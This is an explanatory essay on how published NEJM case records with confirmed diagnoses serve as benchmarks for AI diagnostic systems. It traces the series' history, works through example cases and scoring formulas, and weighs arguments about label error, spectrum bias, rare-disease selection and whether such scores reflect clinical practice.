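# Published Case Records with Confirmed Diagnoses as Tests of AI Diagnosis

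## What a clinicopathological case record is, and how computers came to be tested on them

A clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a teaching exercise in which a doctor reasons aloud through a real patient's illness before colleagues reveal the confirmed diagnosis. The published write-up is called a case record. The best-known series is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching hospital in Boston. More than 7,000 of its cases have appeared since October 1923 in what is now the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Doctors around the world read them for practice, trying to name the disease before they reach the answer.

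Researchers have long used the same cases to test diagnostic software because the cases are hard, they come as text, and many end with a diagnosis reached by examining tissue, growing a microbe or performing an autopsy. Today the software is mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and their developers publish scores on case records as evidence of diagnostic skill. People disagree about how good that evidence is, and much of the disagreement stems from how the cases are produced and why doctors wrote them.

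### Cabot's conferences

In 1898 Walter Cannon, then a student at Harvard Medical School, argued for replacing the standard four-hour lecture with something more active. A college roommate of his went on to Harvard Law School, where students learned from cases, and the method impressed Cannon, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*. Richard Cabot, a physician at the hospital, took up the idea and made case discussion a formal part of the third-year course in 1900.

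The conference itself began ten years later, in 1910, when Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright started presenting the cases of patients who had died, according to *Shop talk heard ’round the World* (2025), a history from the hospital's Russell Museum. Every Thursday at noon, an expert went through a patient's history, took questions from the audience about the method, and committed to a diagnosis. The autopsy result came next, and at the time only an autopsy could settle the diagnosis.

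Cabot started mailing the write-ups to subscribers in 1915, four a week for $5 a year. In 1923 the Boston Medical and Surgical Journal, which later became NEJM, began to print them. (The hospital's page gives 1924, but the museum's date of October 1923 is more exact and agrees with Harvard's accounts.)

The organisers were willing to print mistakes from the beginning. When a student asked whether Cabot had considered rheumatic pneumonia, Cabot replied, "That's a good idea: I never thought of it." The autopsy proved the student right. In 1978 NEJM published a misdiagnosis by Arnold Relman, its longtime editor. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a 1960 collection of the cases, held that a wrong answer does not matter when the true diagnosis is nearly unattainable, so long as the discussion is instructive. Massachusetts General Hospital still quotes the remark. It is odd to use such cases as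 an examination with right and wrong answers, but they are very convenient for testers because the record preserves both the expert's conclusion, right or wrong, and what the patient turned out to have.

Two later changes affect how researchers can use the series. As anaesthesia improved and fewer patients died undiagnosed, surgical biopsy often replaced autopsy as the way to confirm a diagnosis, and laboratory tests, cultures, genetic tests and better imaging followed. By 2002 these tools were so good that there were fewer real mysteries to present, so the editor at the time, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment, in which the experts know the diagnosis in advance and have to decide how to treat it. The series now publishes about forty records a year, and researchers who compare a computer's diagnoses with a human expert's have to leave out those in which the expert already knew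 the diagnosis.

### The parts of a record, in one recent case

A diagnostic case record opens with the patient's own doctors presenting the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging, but not the test that settled the case. The discussant, an expert who had no part in the patient's care, then works through the differential diagnosis (the set of conditions that could explain the illness) and argues for the most likely one. Afterwards, the patient's doctors report the decisive test and the final diagnosis, often with some discussion of treatment. *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, a Harvard Medical School article by Caruso, describes the modern conference in much the same order and quotes the Harvard researcher Arjun Manrai on the difficulty of the cases, which he says are full of distractions and red herrings.

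Case 28-2025, which NEJM published in October 2025, has plenty of both. The patient, a 36-year-old man, developed a dull pain in the right lower abdomen and back about two weeks before he came to the hospital. Fever and body aches followed nine days later, then nausea, vomiting, a cough and trouble breathing. By the time an urgent care clinic sent him to the emergency department, his eyes were turning yellow, his blood pressure was low and his oxygen saturation was 85%. The news article *man gets drunk wakes up with a medical mystery* describes the rest of the presentation. He worked in construction, had moved from Central America 16 years before, and drank four or five beers on a weeknight and up to a dozen a day at weekends. His platelets were extremely low. Scans showed hazy lungs, an enlarged liver, swollen lymph nodes, a clot in the vein from the right kidney and, on close inspection,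 an unusual bridge of soft tissue between that kidney and the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Blood cultures grew *Streptococcus anginosus*, a bacterium that usually lives harmlessly in the upper airway but can cause infection after an injury to the gut.

The discussant was Gurpreet Dhaliwal of the University of California, San Francisco. Dhaliwal could not find one disease that accounted for everything, so looked for a chain of events. The man had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which explained the blood and liver findings. The bacterium suggested a damaged gut, and the thickened duodenum with its soft-tissue bridge showed where the damage probably was. For the lungs, Dhaliwal considered soil organisms from building sites and parasites found in Central America, but the pattern on the scans fitted aspiration (breathing in food or fluid) better, which sometimes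 happens to heavy drinkers. Someone who loses control of swallowing badly enough to inhale food might also swallow something that is not food. The scans had shown no such object, and because coins, batteries and small bones tend to show up on scans while plant matter does not, Dhaliwal most suspected a wooden toothpick.

The decisive test was an endoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera into the gut. Done on the man's third day in hospital, it showed a toothpick running through the duodenum into the right kidney. Doctors removed the toothpick and gave him antibiotics, and he recovered fully.

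When testing computers, a confirmed diagnosis means one that tissue, autopsy, a culture, a genetic result or some other decisive test has settled. The toothpick and the bacterium both qualify, because doctors saw and removed the toothpick and the bacterium grew in culture. The aspiration pneumonia is slightly less certain, because Dhaliwal inferred it from the drinking and the pattern on the scans, and the news account mentions no comparably direct test for it. A single "final diagnosis" can therefore include some parts that are better established than others.

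### Turning a record into a test

To turn a case record into a test, a researcher gives a program the text that comes before the discussant's analysis, asks what the patient has, and compares the answer with the record's final diagnosis.

Researchers choose where to cut off the case text. Many keep the entire presentation, but one version of the test in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* stopped much sooner. The text of an NEJM case runs speaker by speaker, and the researchers kept only the opening speech, in which one doctor gives the first part of the history. They dropped the radiologist and everyone else who followed, because a correct guess is most useful early on, when it can still guide the choice of tests.

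The form of the reply is a choice as well. A discussant gives an argument, which is awkward to score by the hundred, so researchers usually ask a program for a ranked list with the likeliest condition at the top. "Differential diagnosis" in the AI literature generally means such a list. The usual measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries:

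top-k accuracy = (cases with the correct diagnosis at rank k or better) ÷ (all cases attempted)

Suppose a program attempts four cases. It ranks the right answer first in one, fourth in another and eighth in a third, and misses it in the last. Its top-1 accuracy is 25%, its top-5 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 75%. These scores differ only in how far down the list the right answer may appear, so one system's top-10 score cannot be compared with another's top-1 score. Top-k accuracy also takes no account of the other diagnoses on the list. A program that ranked "swallowed toothpick" fifth, behind four conditions that would each have sent the doctors looking in the wrong place, would get full credit under top-5 accuracy.

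### Computers and case records before 2024

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of testing diagnostic programs on cases to a 1959 paper in *Science* by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted. Ledley and Lusted wanted to give medical reasoning a mathematical basis, and they advocated cases as the standard for evaluating computer systems that attempted it. NEJM's conferences became the favourite source of cases. Brodeur and colleagues report that every type of program for generating differentials has since been tested on them, from simple Bayesian systems through rule-based ones to symptom checkers that accept ordinary language.

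A Bayesian system starts from how common each disease is and adjusts for the patient's findings. In the simplest version it treats the findings as independent of one another once the disease is fixed, and multiplies:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

The program does this for every disease in its table and sorts the results. The method has three weaknesses, all visible in the toothpick case. Somebody has to supply all those probabilities. Findings in a real patient are seldom independent, as when the low blood pressure and the low platelets both came from the sepsis. And the program can never rank a disease first if nobody entered it in the table, however well it fits.

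The classic test of the rule-based generation dates from 1982. INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program, tried to cover all of internal medicine. It scored each disease by how strongly the patient's findings suggested it, and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease didn't explain. Its developers, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers, ran it on 19 of the Massachusetts General case records and published the results in NEJM itself. It did about as well as the hospital's clinicians on those cases and worse than the discussants. The developers judged it too unreliable for use with patients, and listed among its faults an inability to reason about anatomy or the order of events. Dhaliwal's solution depends on both kinds of reasoning, since it involves a tissue bridge between two neighbouring organs and a sequence from drinking to swallowing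 to perforation.

Symptom checkers later let people type their complaints in plain words. They and the other differential generators of the 2010s were tested in the same way, and Brodeur and colleagues collected published results on NEJM cases going back to 2012. Many studies of these tools didn't have doctors attempt the cases for comparison. Brodeur and colleagues think that was justifiable at the time, because the programs performed so poorly overall that a human baseline would have added little.

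Then, in 2023, researchers gave 70 of the conferences to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Any medical information it used came from its training text rather than from a table of diseases filled in for it. Its list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9% of the cases, according to Brodeur and colleagues, who later used the same 70. Several generations of stronger models have come out since, but the result changed what researchers wanted from the case records. For decades they had wanted to find out whether a machine could do respectably at all, and a crude score on a hard case was enough for that. Once a general model could, the details of the test mattered much more, including how much of the case the model was given and when.

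### Whole cases and cases in steps

When a program is given the complete presentation, someone else has already decided which questions to ask and which scans to order, and those decisions are a large part of a doctor's work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an alternative built at Microsoft, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The person or program under test receives a summary of two or three sentences and has to request everything else. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in answer to a specific question or test order.

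One of the cases they use for illustration is *Case 15-2025* (Hunter, Saubidet and colleagues, 2025), published in NEJM in May 2025. According to the summary, a 52-year-old man went to a hospital in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure. Imaging showed opacities in his lungs, and his hematocrit, the proportion of the blood made up of red cells, was 56.9%. The summary gives no other details. A solver might ask about travel and animals, order cultures, or look for an autoimmune disease that attacks the lungs and kidneys together.

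The answer was hantavirus, an infection that people usually catch from rodents and that makes the small blood vessels of the lungs leak. The high hematocrit fits, because blood that loses fluid becomes more concentrated. In the teaching video *What a case of Hantavirus looks like*, Bernard, a doctor, goes through the alternatives. Tests for the common respiratory infections came back negative, nothing in the blood or the history suggested autoimmune disease, and then antibody and molecular tests for hantavirus came back positive. Nebula's listing of the video (2026) cites the NEJM record. Bernard changes some details (the video's patient falls ill after a trip to Argentina, while the NEJM patient was in hospital there), so the video is better evidence for the diagnosis than for the exact course of the illness. In SDBench, the virus test results would stay hidden until the solver ordered the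 tests.

Four projects dominate the current work on case records. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google language model tuned for diagnosis, and its developers showed it each case whole. MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, and it works through SDBench's cases step by step. In the o1-preview study, Brodeur and colleagues tested an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They used several kinds of diagnostic exercise and gave the model each NEJM conference case whole. Buckley, Conci and colleagues built Dr. CaBot, an AI discussant named after Richard Cabot, at Harvard (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, 2025). It receives the whole presentation with its images and produces a written discussion and a narrated slide talk. NEJM printed its discussion of the toothpick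 case after Dhaliwal's.

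## The view that confirmed cases provide a standard independent of expert opinion

Many researchers who test AI on case records believe that these cases, unlike most medical benchmarks, can show that a system diagnoses better than doctors. They argue that this requires correct answers that don't depend on doctors' own judgement. Suppose every doctor who saw the man in Case 28-2025 had blamed pneumonia. An endoscopy would still have found the toothpick, so a program that guessed a toothpick would have been marked correct, even though its answer would have been an error if judged against the doctors' shared opinion.

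Microsoft's claims for MAI-DxO depend on this view. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the company's announcement of the system, describes comparing each answer with the "gold-standard outcome published in the NEJM". The full paper by Nori and colleagues has a section headed "Explaining superhuman performance", and they hope that "superhuman diagnostic capabilities" could improve care where doctors are scarce. Brodeur and colleagues, who call the NEJM conferences an "aspirational goal post" for diagnostic programs, also used "superhuman" in the title of their 2024 preprint, but dropped it when *Science* published the study. Only the cases' confirmed answers, not their long use as a test, could justify a word like "superhuman".

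### Answer keys made from opinion

In this field, ground truth means the answer that a tester marks a system against, whether or not that answer is correct. In much of medical AI, doctors supply it. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment article in *Nature Medicine*, lists several benchmarks of this kind. HealthBench grades health conversations on 48,562 criteria written by physicians. In SCT-Bench, the system judges how new information should change a diagnosis or treatment plan, and the benchmark scores its reply against the spread of answers from an expert panel. NOHARM uses 12,747 expert annotations to judge whether a recommendation would help or harm the patient.

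No biopsy can settle how urgently a patient needs to be seen, so a benchmark of urgency has little choice but to rely on expert opinion, and experts can disagree. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgements of urgency, a physician reviewed 20 highly ambiguous cases and agreed with the label from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, in 10 and with the expert panel's label in 6. This was one physician and a small sample, but a larger sample wouldn't show who was right. In all 10 cases where the physician rejected the model's label, the physician still rated its account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5, so the two probably recognised the same uncertainty but chose different levels of urgency.

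Such disagreement also distorts scores. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model it as a coin toss. If each doctor has probability p of choosing the majority answer, then an equally good doctor marked against that majority has an expected accuracy of p. That doctor's chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100 is about 1 in 60,000 when p is 0.6 and 99% when p is 0.9. Having an adjudicator settle disputes doesn't help much, because a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way, and Elangovan and colleagues treat the ruling as another expert opinion.

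They checked the model on 500 chest X-rays, using an answer key set by five radiologists and test answers from three others. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five agreed and 63% where the five split three to two. On images with an undisputed key, the three beat two leading AI models at spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers by more than 22 points on F1 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms). On the most disputed images, the AI models scored about 4 points higher. The AI models may be better on difficult images, or the key may be too unreliable there to measure skill, and telling which would require some other source of truth.

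### The label ceiling

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) describe the general problem by distinguishing how often a system is right from how often it agrees with human labels. Researchers often confuse the two, and a benchmark measures the second. Treating the labels as truth, they write, "implicitly assumes the superiority of the human".

Let a be the system's true accuracy and e the label error, the share of cases in which the recorded answer is wrong. A system earns a mark whenever its answer matches the label, and there are two ways for that to happen:

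measured score = P(both right) + P(both wrong, with the same wrong answer)

If the system's mistakes have nothing to do with the labeller's, the first term is a(1 − e). Writing s for the second term, the shared errors, gives

measured score = a(1 − e) + s

If the mistakes are independent, s is small. It can't exceed e(1 − a), the chance that both are wrong, and is usually far lower, because there are thousands of diseases and two unrelated wrong diagnoses seldom match.

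Suppose an expert labels 100 cases, 80 of them correctly, and a model diagnoses 95 of the same cases correctly. Of the 80 correctly labelled cases, the model gets 95%, or 76, right. It also gets 19 of the 20 mislabelled cases right, but those answers are marked wrong because they differ from the expert's labels. Its score is therefore about 76. A program that copied every one of the expert's labels would score 100, although only 80 of its diagnoses would be correct.

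If confirmed diagnoses that are right in 98 cases replace the expert's labels, the same model scores about 93. The copy of the expert drops to about 78, provided that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the few errors in the confirmed diagnoses.

| Who answers | Truly right, of 100 | Score when labels are right in 80 | Score when labels are right in 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the expert labeller | 80 | 100 | about 78 |
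| A second doctor who shares half the labeller's mistakes | 80 | 80 | about 78 |
| A model with independent mistakes | 95 | about 76 | about 93 |
| A perfect diagnostician | 100 | 80 | 98 |

The table includes the second doctor because it is often wrong to assume that errors are independent. Doctors read the same textbooks and are misled by the same irrelevant findings. Suppose this doctor is wrong in 20 cases, and in 10 of them gives the same wrong answer as the labeller. The two then agree in 70 cases where both are right and 10 where both are wrong, for a score of 80. The benchmark therefore wrongly ranks a doctor who is right 80% of the time above a model that is right 95% of the time.

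Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may pick up the same mistakes. That would raise the model's score, though only so far. If all five of its errors coincided with the expert's, it would score 85. If all five fell on correctly labelled cases, it would score 75. More generally, when a system is more accurate than its labels, its score can be at most

1 − [a − (1 − e)]

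The term in square brackets is the system's actual lead over the labeller. Each point of that lead lowers the system's highest possible score by one point.

Human labels can sometimes reveal a better-than-human system. When mistakes are independent, errors in the labels lower everyone's score, and a second doctor with 80% accuracy would score only about 64%, compared with the model's 76%. Xu and colleagues turn this into a test for cases where several people have labelled each item. The annotators' rate of agreement with one another puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. In a large pool where pairs agree on 64% of items, for example, the average annotator can be right on at most 80% (the square root of 0.64), as long as one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. A model that matches the pooled answer on more than 80% of items must then be better than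 the average annotator. This guarantee also requires that, where the pooled answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A model that had absorbed the doctors' shared misconceptions might not meet that condition.

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases about treatment decisions, with a scoring scheme that 25 physician experts had agreed on. The model's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional resources. A key based on expert opinion can therefore show that a system outperforms ordinary doctors, but not that it outperforms the experts who wrote the key, since they would by definition get full marks. I think the independence argument holds in this narrower form, and it matters most for systems that might be better than the best available panel.

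### Hard cases with old answers

Difficulty also helps explain the choice of NEJM's cases, since many easy diagnoses are confirmed by biopsy too. A test that everyone passes can't distinguish a very good system from a better one. King and Nori point out that models already get near-perfect marks on the US medical licensing examination. In OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, Peter Brodeur likewise says researchers can't track progress with multiple-choice tests because "we're already at the ceiling". In Microsoft's first study, the best of 21 generalist doctors solved 41% of the NEJM cases, which leaves a lot of room to measure better performance.

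Errors in the published diagnoses hardly mattered when programs scored 30%, but they matter a good deal now that scores are much higher. MAI-DxO scored 83.2% in the October 2026 version of the study, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. If the published diagnoses are all correct, the system still misses about one case in six. If one in ten is wrong and the mistakes are independent, its true accuracy is nearer 92%, and errors in the published diagnoses account for over half of the apparent shortfall.

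Another attraction of confirmed cases is that the diagnosis was made before the model gave its answer. A pathologist who reported on a patient in 1995 could not have favoured or marked down a language model, or been swayed by its fluent explanation. However, an old diagnosis may also be in the model's training text. A model that has memorised the record will match the published diagnosis even where that diagnosis is wrong, so it shares every label error and its score gives no information about the term a in the formula.

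Researchers respond by testing on new cases. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases. Most of those 56 were published after the models' training data ended. They also ran MAI-DxO on Case 18-2025 the day NEJM published it. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of cases from after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that the later group had only about 34 cases, too few to rule out a modest effect.

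The long history of the series also lets researchers compare systems built years apart. Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview on the 70 cases that an earlier team had given to GPT-4. The two models did equally well on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. If each model had been judged against a new panel of experts, it would have been hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the panel. The published diagnoses stay the same, so the remaining worry is whether the two sets of graders were equally generous.

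### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if e is small, and a final diagnosis can still be wrong. Microsoft's second test set takes its answers from the hospital charts of emergency patients rather than from NEJM. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of those cases corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses (18%), which is close to the error rate of the bad labeller in the worked example. Case records should have a much lower error rate because so many of their diagnoses rest on tissue or a culture, but this is a prediction that the evidence would have to confirm.

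The argument also needs the decisive test to be independent of the doctors' opinions, which is only partly true, as MAI-DxO's attempt at Case 18-2025 shows. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened soft tissue around her heart, kidneys and large blood vessels. The system's first hypothesis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes such thickening, and it ordered a blood test. The record didn't include this test, and in such cases the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible finding, here a normal result. MAI-DxO then put Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer, at the top of its list and requested a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, which it called the decisive test. The biopsy was meant to find foamy cells that carried one protein marker and lacked another.

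A stain for a protein is good evidence, and it could have proved everyone involved wrong. But someone had to decide where to put the needle and which stains to request, and a pathologist has to recognise the cells. If the pathologist knows what the clinicians suspect, their mistake can end up in the answer key. So a confirmed diagnosis is independent of the discussant's guess and depends much less on opinion than a panel vote does, but it still involves human judgement. The ceiling will rise as the formula predicts only if the remaining errors are few and differ from those that doctors and models tend to make.

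Marking the answers can also involve opinion. A program may answer "lymphoma" where the record names a particular type of lymphoma, and a person or another model has to decide whether that counts as correct. If the marking is inconsistent, the score will be unreliable even if the confirmed diagnoses are right.

Finally, whether a system is "superhuman" depends on which humans it is compared with. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is a single physician or a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists, and King and Nori say that no single physician can span the full complexity of the series. The cases can show that a system outperforms individual doctors, but not that it outperforms the hospital, because the hospital's own diagnosis counts as the correct answer. The system may still need less information than the hospital did. When researchers give it only the text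 from before the decisive test, a correct answer means that it named the disease without a result the hospital needed, such as a biopsy.

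## The view that published cases are teaching puzzles and say little about medical practice

Many clinicians accept that the published diagnoses are mostly right but doubt that a system's scores on these cases are good evidence of how it would perform in a clinic. Journal editors choose instructive cases, and by the time a case appears in print, other doctors have collected, checked and tidied the facts. Patients also need more than a diagnosis. On this view, a system could fairly earn a high score and still do little to help ordinary patients, or even harm them.

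Such objections became common after Brodeur and colleagues published their o1-preview study in April 2026. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London says that success on Boston case vignettes reveals little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Faisal has a stake, since he leads a project to build a European medical model, but others without that stake agree. Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote in a *Science* commentary that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", which allenlimd quotes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) complains more broadly that many claims of "superhuman" performance rely on narrow benchmarks. Microsoft's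 claims drew the same response a year earlier, when Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) called the contest between AI and doctors "the wrong question" in *AI vs doctors*.

The researchers who build the tests agree with critics that the cases are unusual, but disagree about how much that matters. Buckley and colleagues describe the NEJM conferences as highly curated and dense with information, and say they are meant to show an idealised process of expert reasoning rather than diagnosis as it happens. Brodeur and colleagues write that models may look better than they would on messy data because clinicians have "cleaned up" the cases.

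### Which patients get into the journal

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 consecutive NEJM cases, so they did not choose among them, but the journal's editors had already been very selective. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormonally active tumour. Even the common diseases are often included because they looked like something else. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards "rare diseases or unusual presentations of common diseases".

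The measured accuracy of any diagnostic test depends on the patients in the study. If researchers try a blood test for bowel cancer on people with advanced tumours and on healthy students, the test will probably look excellent. It will do worse in a clinic, where the tumours are smaller and many patients without cancer have inflamed bowels that set off the same signal. Epidemiologists call this error spectrum bias, because the study covered too narrow a spectrum of patients.

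Case records also cover a narrow spectrum, although it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the score. Rare and misleading illnesses make the cases harder than those in an ordinary clinic. The orderly write-up makes them easier, and its wording may contain hints. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, stresses the second effect in Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study*, and concludes that the study measured theoretical performance rather than clinical practice. The score alone doesn't show whether a system that gets 83% on NEJM cases would do better or worse elsewhere.

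An average score can also hide poor performance in some groups of patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that Brodeur and colleagues had not analysed whether errors were concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those with atypical symptoms. Xing was discussing the study's emergency patients, but a journal that prints about forty records a year could hardly include enough patients of each kind for such an analysis.

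The journal's selection also removes nearly all the patients whom nobody can diagnose. Mind Matters (2025) quotes a Dr Ng, who points out that the cases in Microsoft's benchmark "were already SOLVED and published" and asks whether the AI would stop investigating at the right point. SDBench tests this to some extent, since it adds up the cost of every test and lets the solver decide when to commit to a diagnosis. But every SDBench case has an answer, so persistence usually helps, whereas a doctor with a tired patient and a set of normal results can't be sure there is a diagnosis to find.

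### The missing healthy patients

Every patient in a diagnostic case record has a disease, usually a serious one. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their patients is healthy or has a benign syndrome, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm. A wrong answer on an NEJM case names a disease the patient doesn't have, but that patient has another serious disease. Such mistakes are a poor guide to how often the system would suspect lymphoma in someone with a cold and slightly swollen glands.

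False alarms matter because most people who see a doctor don't have any particular serious disease. Imagine a system that flags 90% of the patients who have a certain disease and 5% of those who don't. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the prevalence, which is the proportion of patients who have the disease:

share of flags that are right = (prevalence × 0.90) ÷ [prevalence × 0.90 + (1 − prevalence) × 0.05]

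| Patients who have the disease | Correct flags per 100,000 patients | False alarms per 100,000 patients | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The system's 90% and 5% rates are the same in every row, and only the prevalence changes. When half the patients have the disease, a doctor can nearly always trust a flag. When one in 1,000 has it, more than 98% of the flags are wrong, and each false alarm may lead to a scan, a biopsy or weeks of fear. This effect is separate from spectrum bias, in which the two rates also change because the patients are different.

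If one person in 1,000 has the disease, half of the system's flags will be right only if it raises false alarms in fewer than about 0.09% of people without the disease. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to run the system on more than 3,000 people without the disease and get no false alarms, and adding more NEJM cases can't substitute for testing those people.

AI systems outscored doctors in two later tests that used hospital charts instead of published cases, but neither test included patients who had been examined, reassured and sent home. The hospital admitted all 76 emergency patients in Brodeur and colleagues' study, as Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026). Microsoft's second set, according to IBTimes UK, consists of 325 encounters that ran from the emergency department to admission.

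SDBench's running bill penalises a system that orders scans indiscriminately, but Nori and colleagues note that the bill leaves out how invasive a test is, the patient's discomfort and the wait for results. Because everyone in the benchmark is ill, the bill also never includes the cost of investigating someone who needed no investigation.

### Knowing that it is a puzzle

Medical students learn that when they hear hoofbeats they should think of horses, not zebras, meaning that they should consider common diseases before rare ones. In NEJM case records, a rare disease is often the better guess. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raises the doubt that MAI-DxO may be good at "finding zebras, not recognising horses".

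The worry has a basis in probability, because a journal's decision to publish a case is itself evidence about the diagnosis. Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain set of findings, 99 have a common infection and one has a rare disease, and that a journal is 200 times as likely to publish a given case of the rare disease as one of the infection. Among published cases with those findings, the odds are then 200 to 99 in favour of the rare disease. A solver who always names the rare disease will be right about two times in three on published cases, but only once in 100 in a clinic.

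An AI system can learn to expect rare diseases without anyone intending it. Microsoft's check on its 56 held-back cases wouldn't reveal this, because they came from the same journal as the older cases, and a system that expected rare diseases would do well on both. Doctors who take these tests can make the same adjustment, though it may come less naturally to family doctors, who are usually right to consider common illnesses first but lose marks for it on these tests.

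There is little evidence on whether current models overrate rare diseases. Brodeur and colleagues used five primary care cases to test how well o1-preview and 553 practitioners estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. They compared the estimates with reference figures that an expert panel had drawn from the medical literature. The model's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's and varied much less than the practitioners' did. According to allenlimd, every group, human and machine, overestimated the probability of low-prevalence conditions. If so, the models share a fault with doctors, and it can't be detected with published case records because overestimating rare conditions improves the score on them.

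### Naming the disease and caring for the patient

Panthagani mainly objects that the final diagnosis is the wrong target for an emergency doctor, whose first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. Asked for five possible diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, an emergency doctor will list dangerous ones such as a heart attack and may leave out heartburn, even though heartburn is more common. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list counts as a failure under top-5 accuracy. So it can be reasonable to put an unlikely disease first because missing it would be dangerous, but not because journals often publish cases of it.

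Panthagani would rather know how often a system misses deadly conditions. Brodeur and colleagues measured something close to this on virtual patients from an NEJM teaching programme, by counting how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included at the first assessment. The median share for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees. The model had a clear lead on other tasks but not on this one, which matters most in an emergency, though with only 18 usable cases the comparison could have missed a real advantage.

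The toothpick case shows how different solving a case can be from treating the patient. The man needed treatment for his low blood pressure and poor oxygen levels long before an endoscopy could reveal the toothpick. Naming the toothpick from the first page would have been impressive, but someone would still have had to keep him alive until the third day.

Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist in Britain's National Health Service, adds that doctors have to listen, examine and comfort, and that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another with nearly the same medical facts. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, says that reaching a tricky final diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect real medicine, where outcomes are subtler and more varied (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, an NPR story on KIOS). But in the same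 story he calls the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time".

These critics are asking about what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written driving exam may be a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor test of whether they can drive. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies the idea to medical AI and reports that checking popular benchmarks against real clinical data revealed significant gaps. It mainly criticizes benchmarks made of licensing exam questions, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to case records. Case records could be checked the same way, but the result would depend on which ability they were claimed to measure. NEJM cases are a reasonable test of whether an AI can name a disease from a full written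 account, but a much weaker test of whether it can look after a patient.

Microsoft's step-by-step format, SDBench, is meant to narrow the gap between published cases and practice. Dominic King, who runs the company's health unit, criticised multiple-choice tests by telling Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). But SDBench also opens with a short summary, and its Gatekeeper answers questions about the patient's history in clinical language. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and describe symptoms in words that could mean several things. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks this messiness helps explain why models with strong benchmark results have had so little effect on care.

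### The missing evidence of benefit

"Evidence that AI tools create value for patients, providers or health systems remains scarce," *Nature Medicine*'s editors wrote in an April 2026 editorial quoted by Futurism. They observed that claims of clinical impact were becoming more common without agreement on how much evidence would make them credible, and that hospitals were often adopting tools too early as a result. The editors called for a framework that sets out how to evaluate medical AI, including which metrics and benchmarks to use. According to MLO's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, they also want ongoing evidence and guidelines that consider clinical impact.

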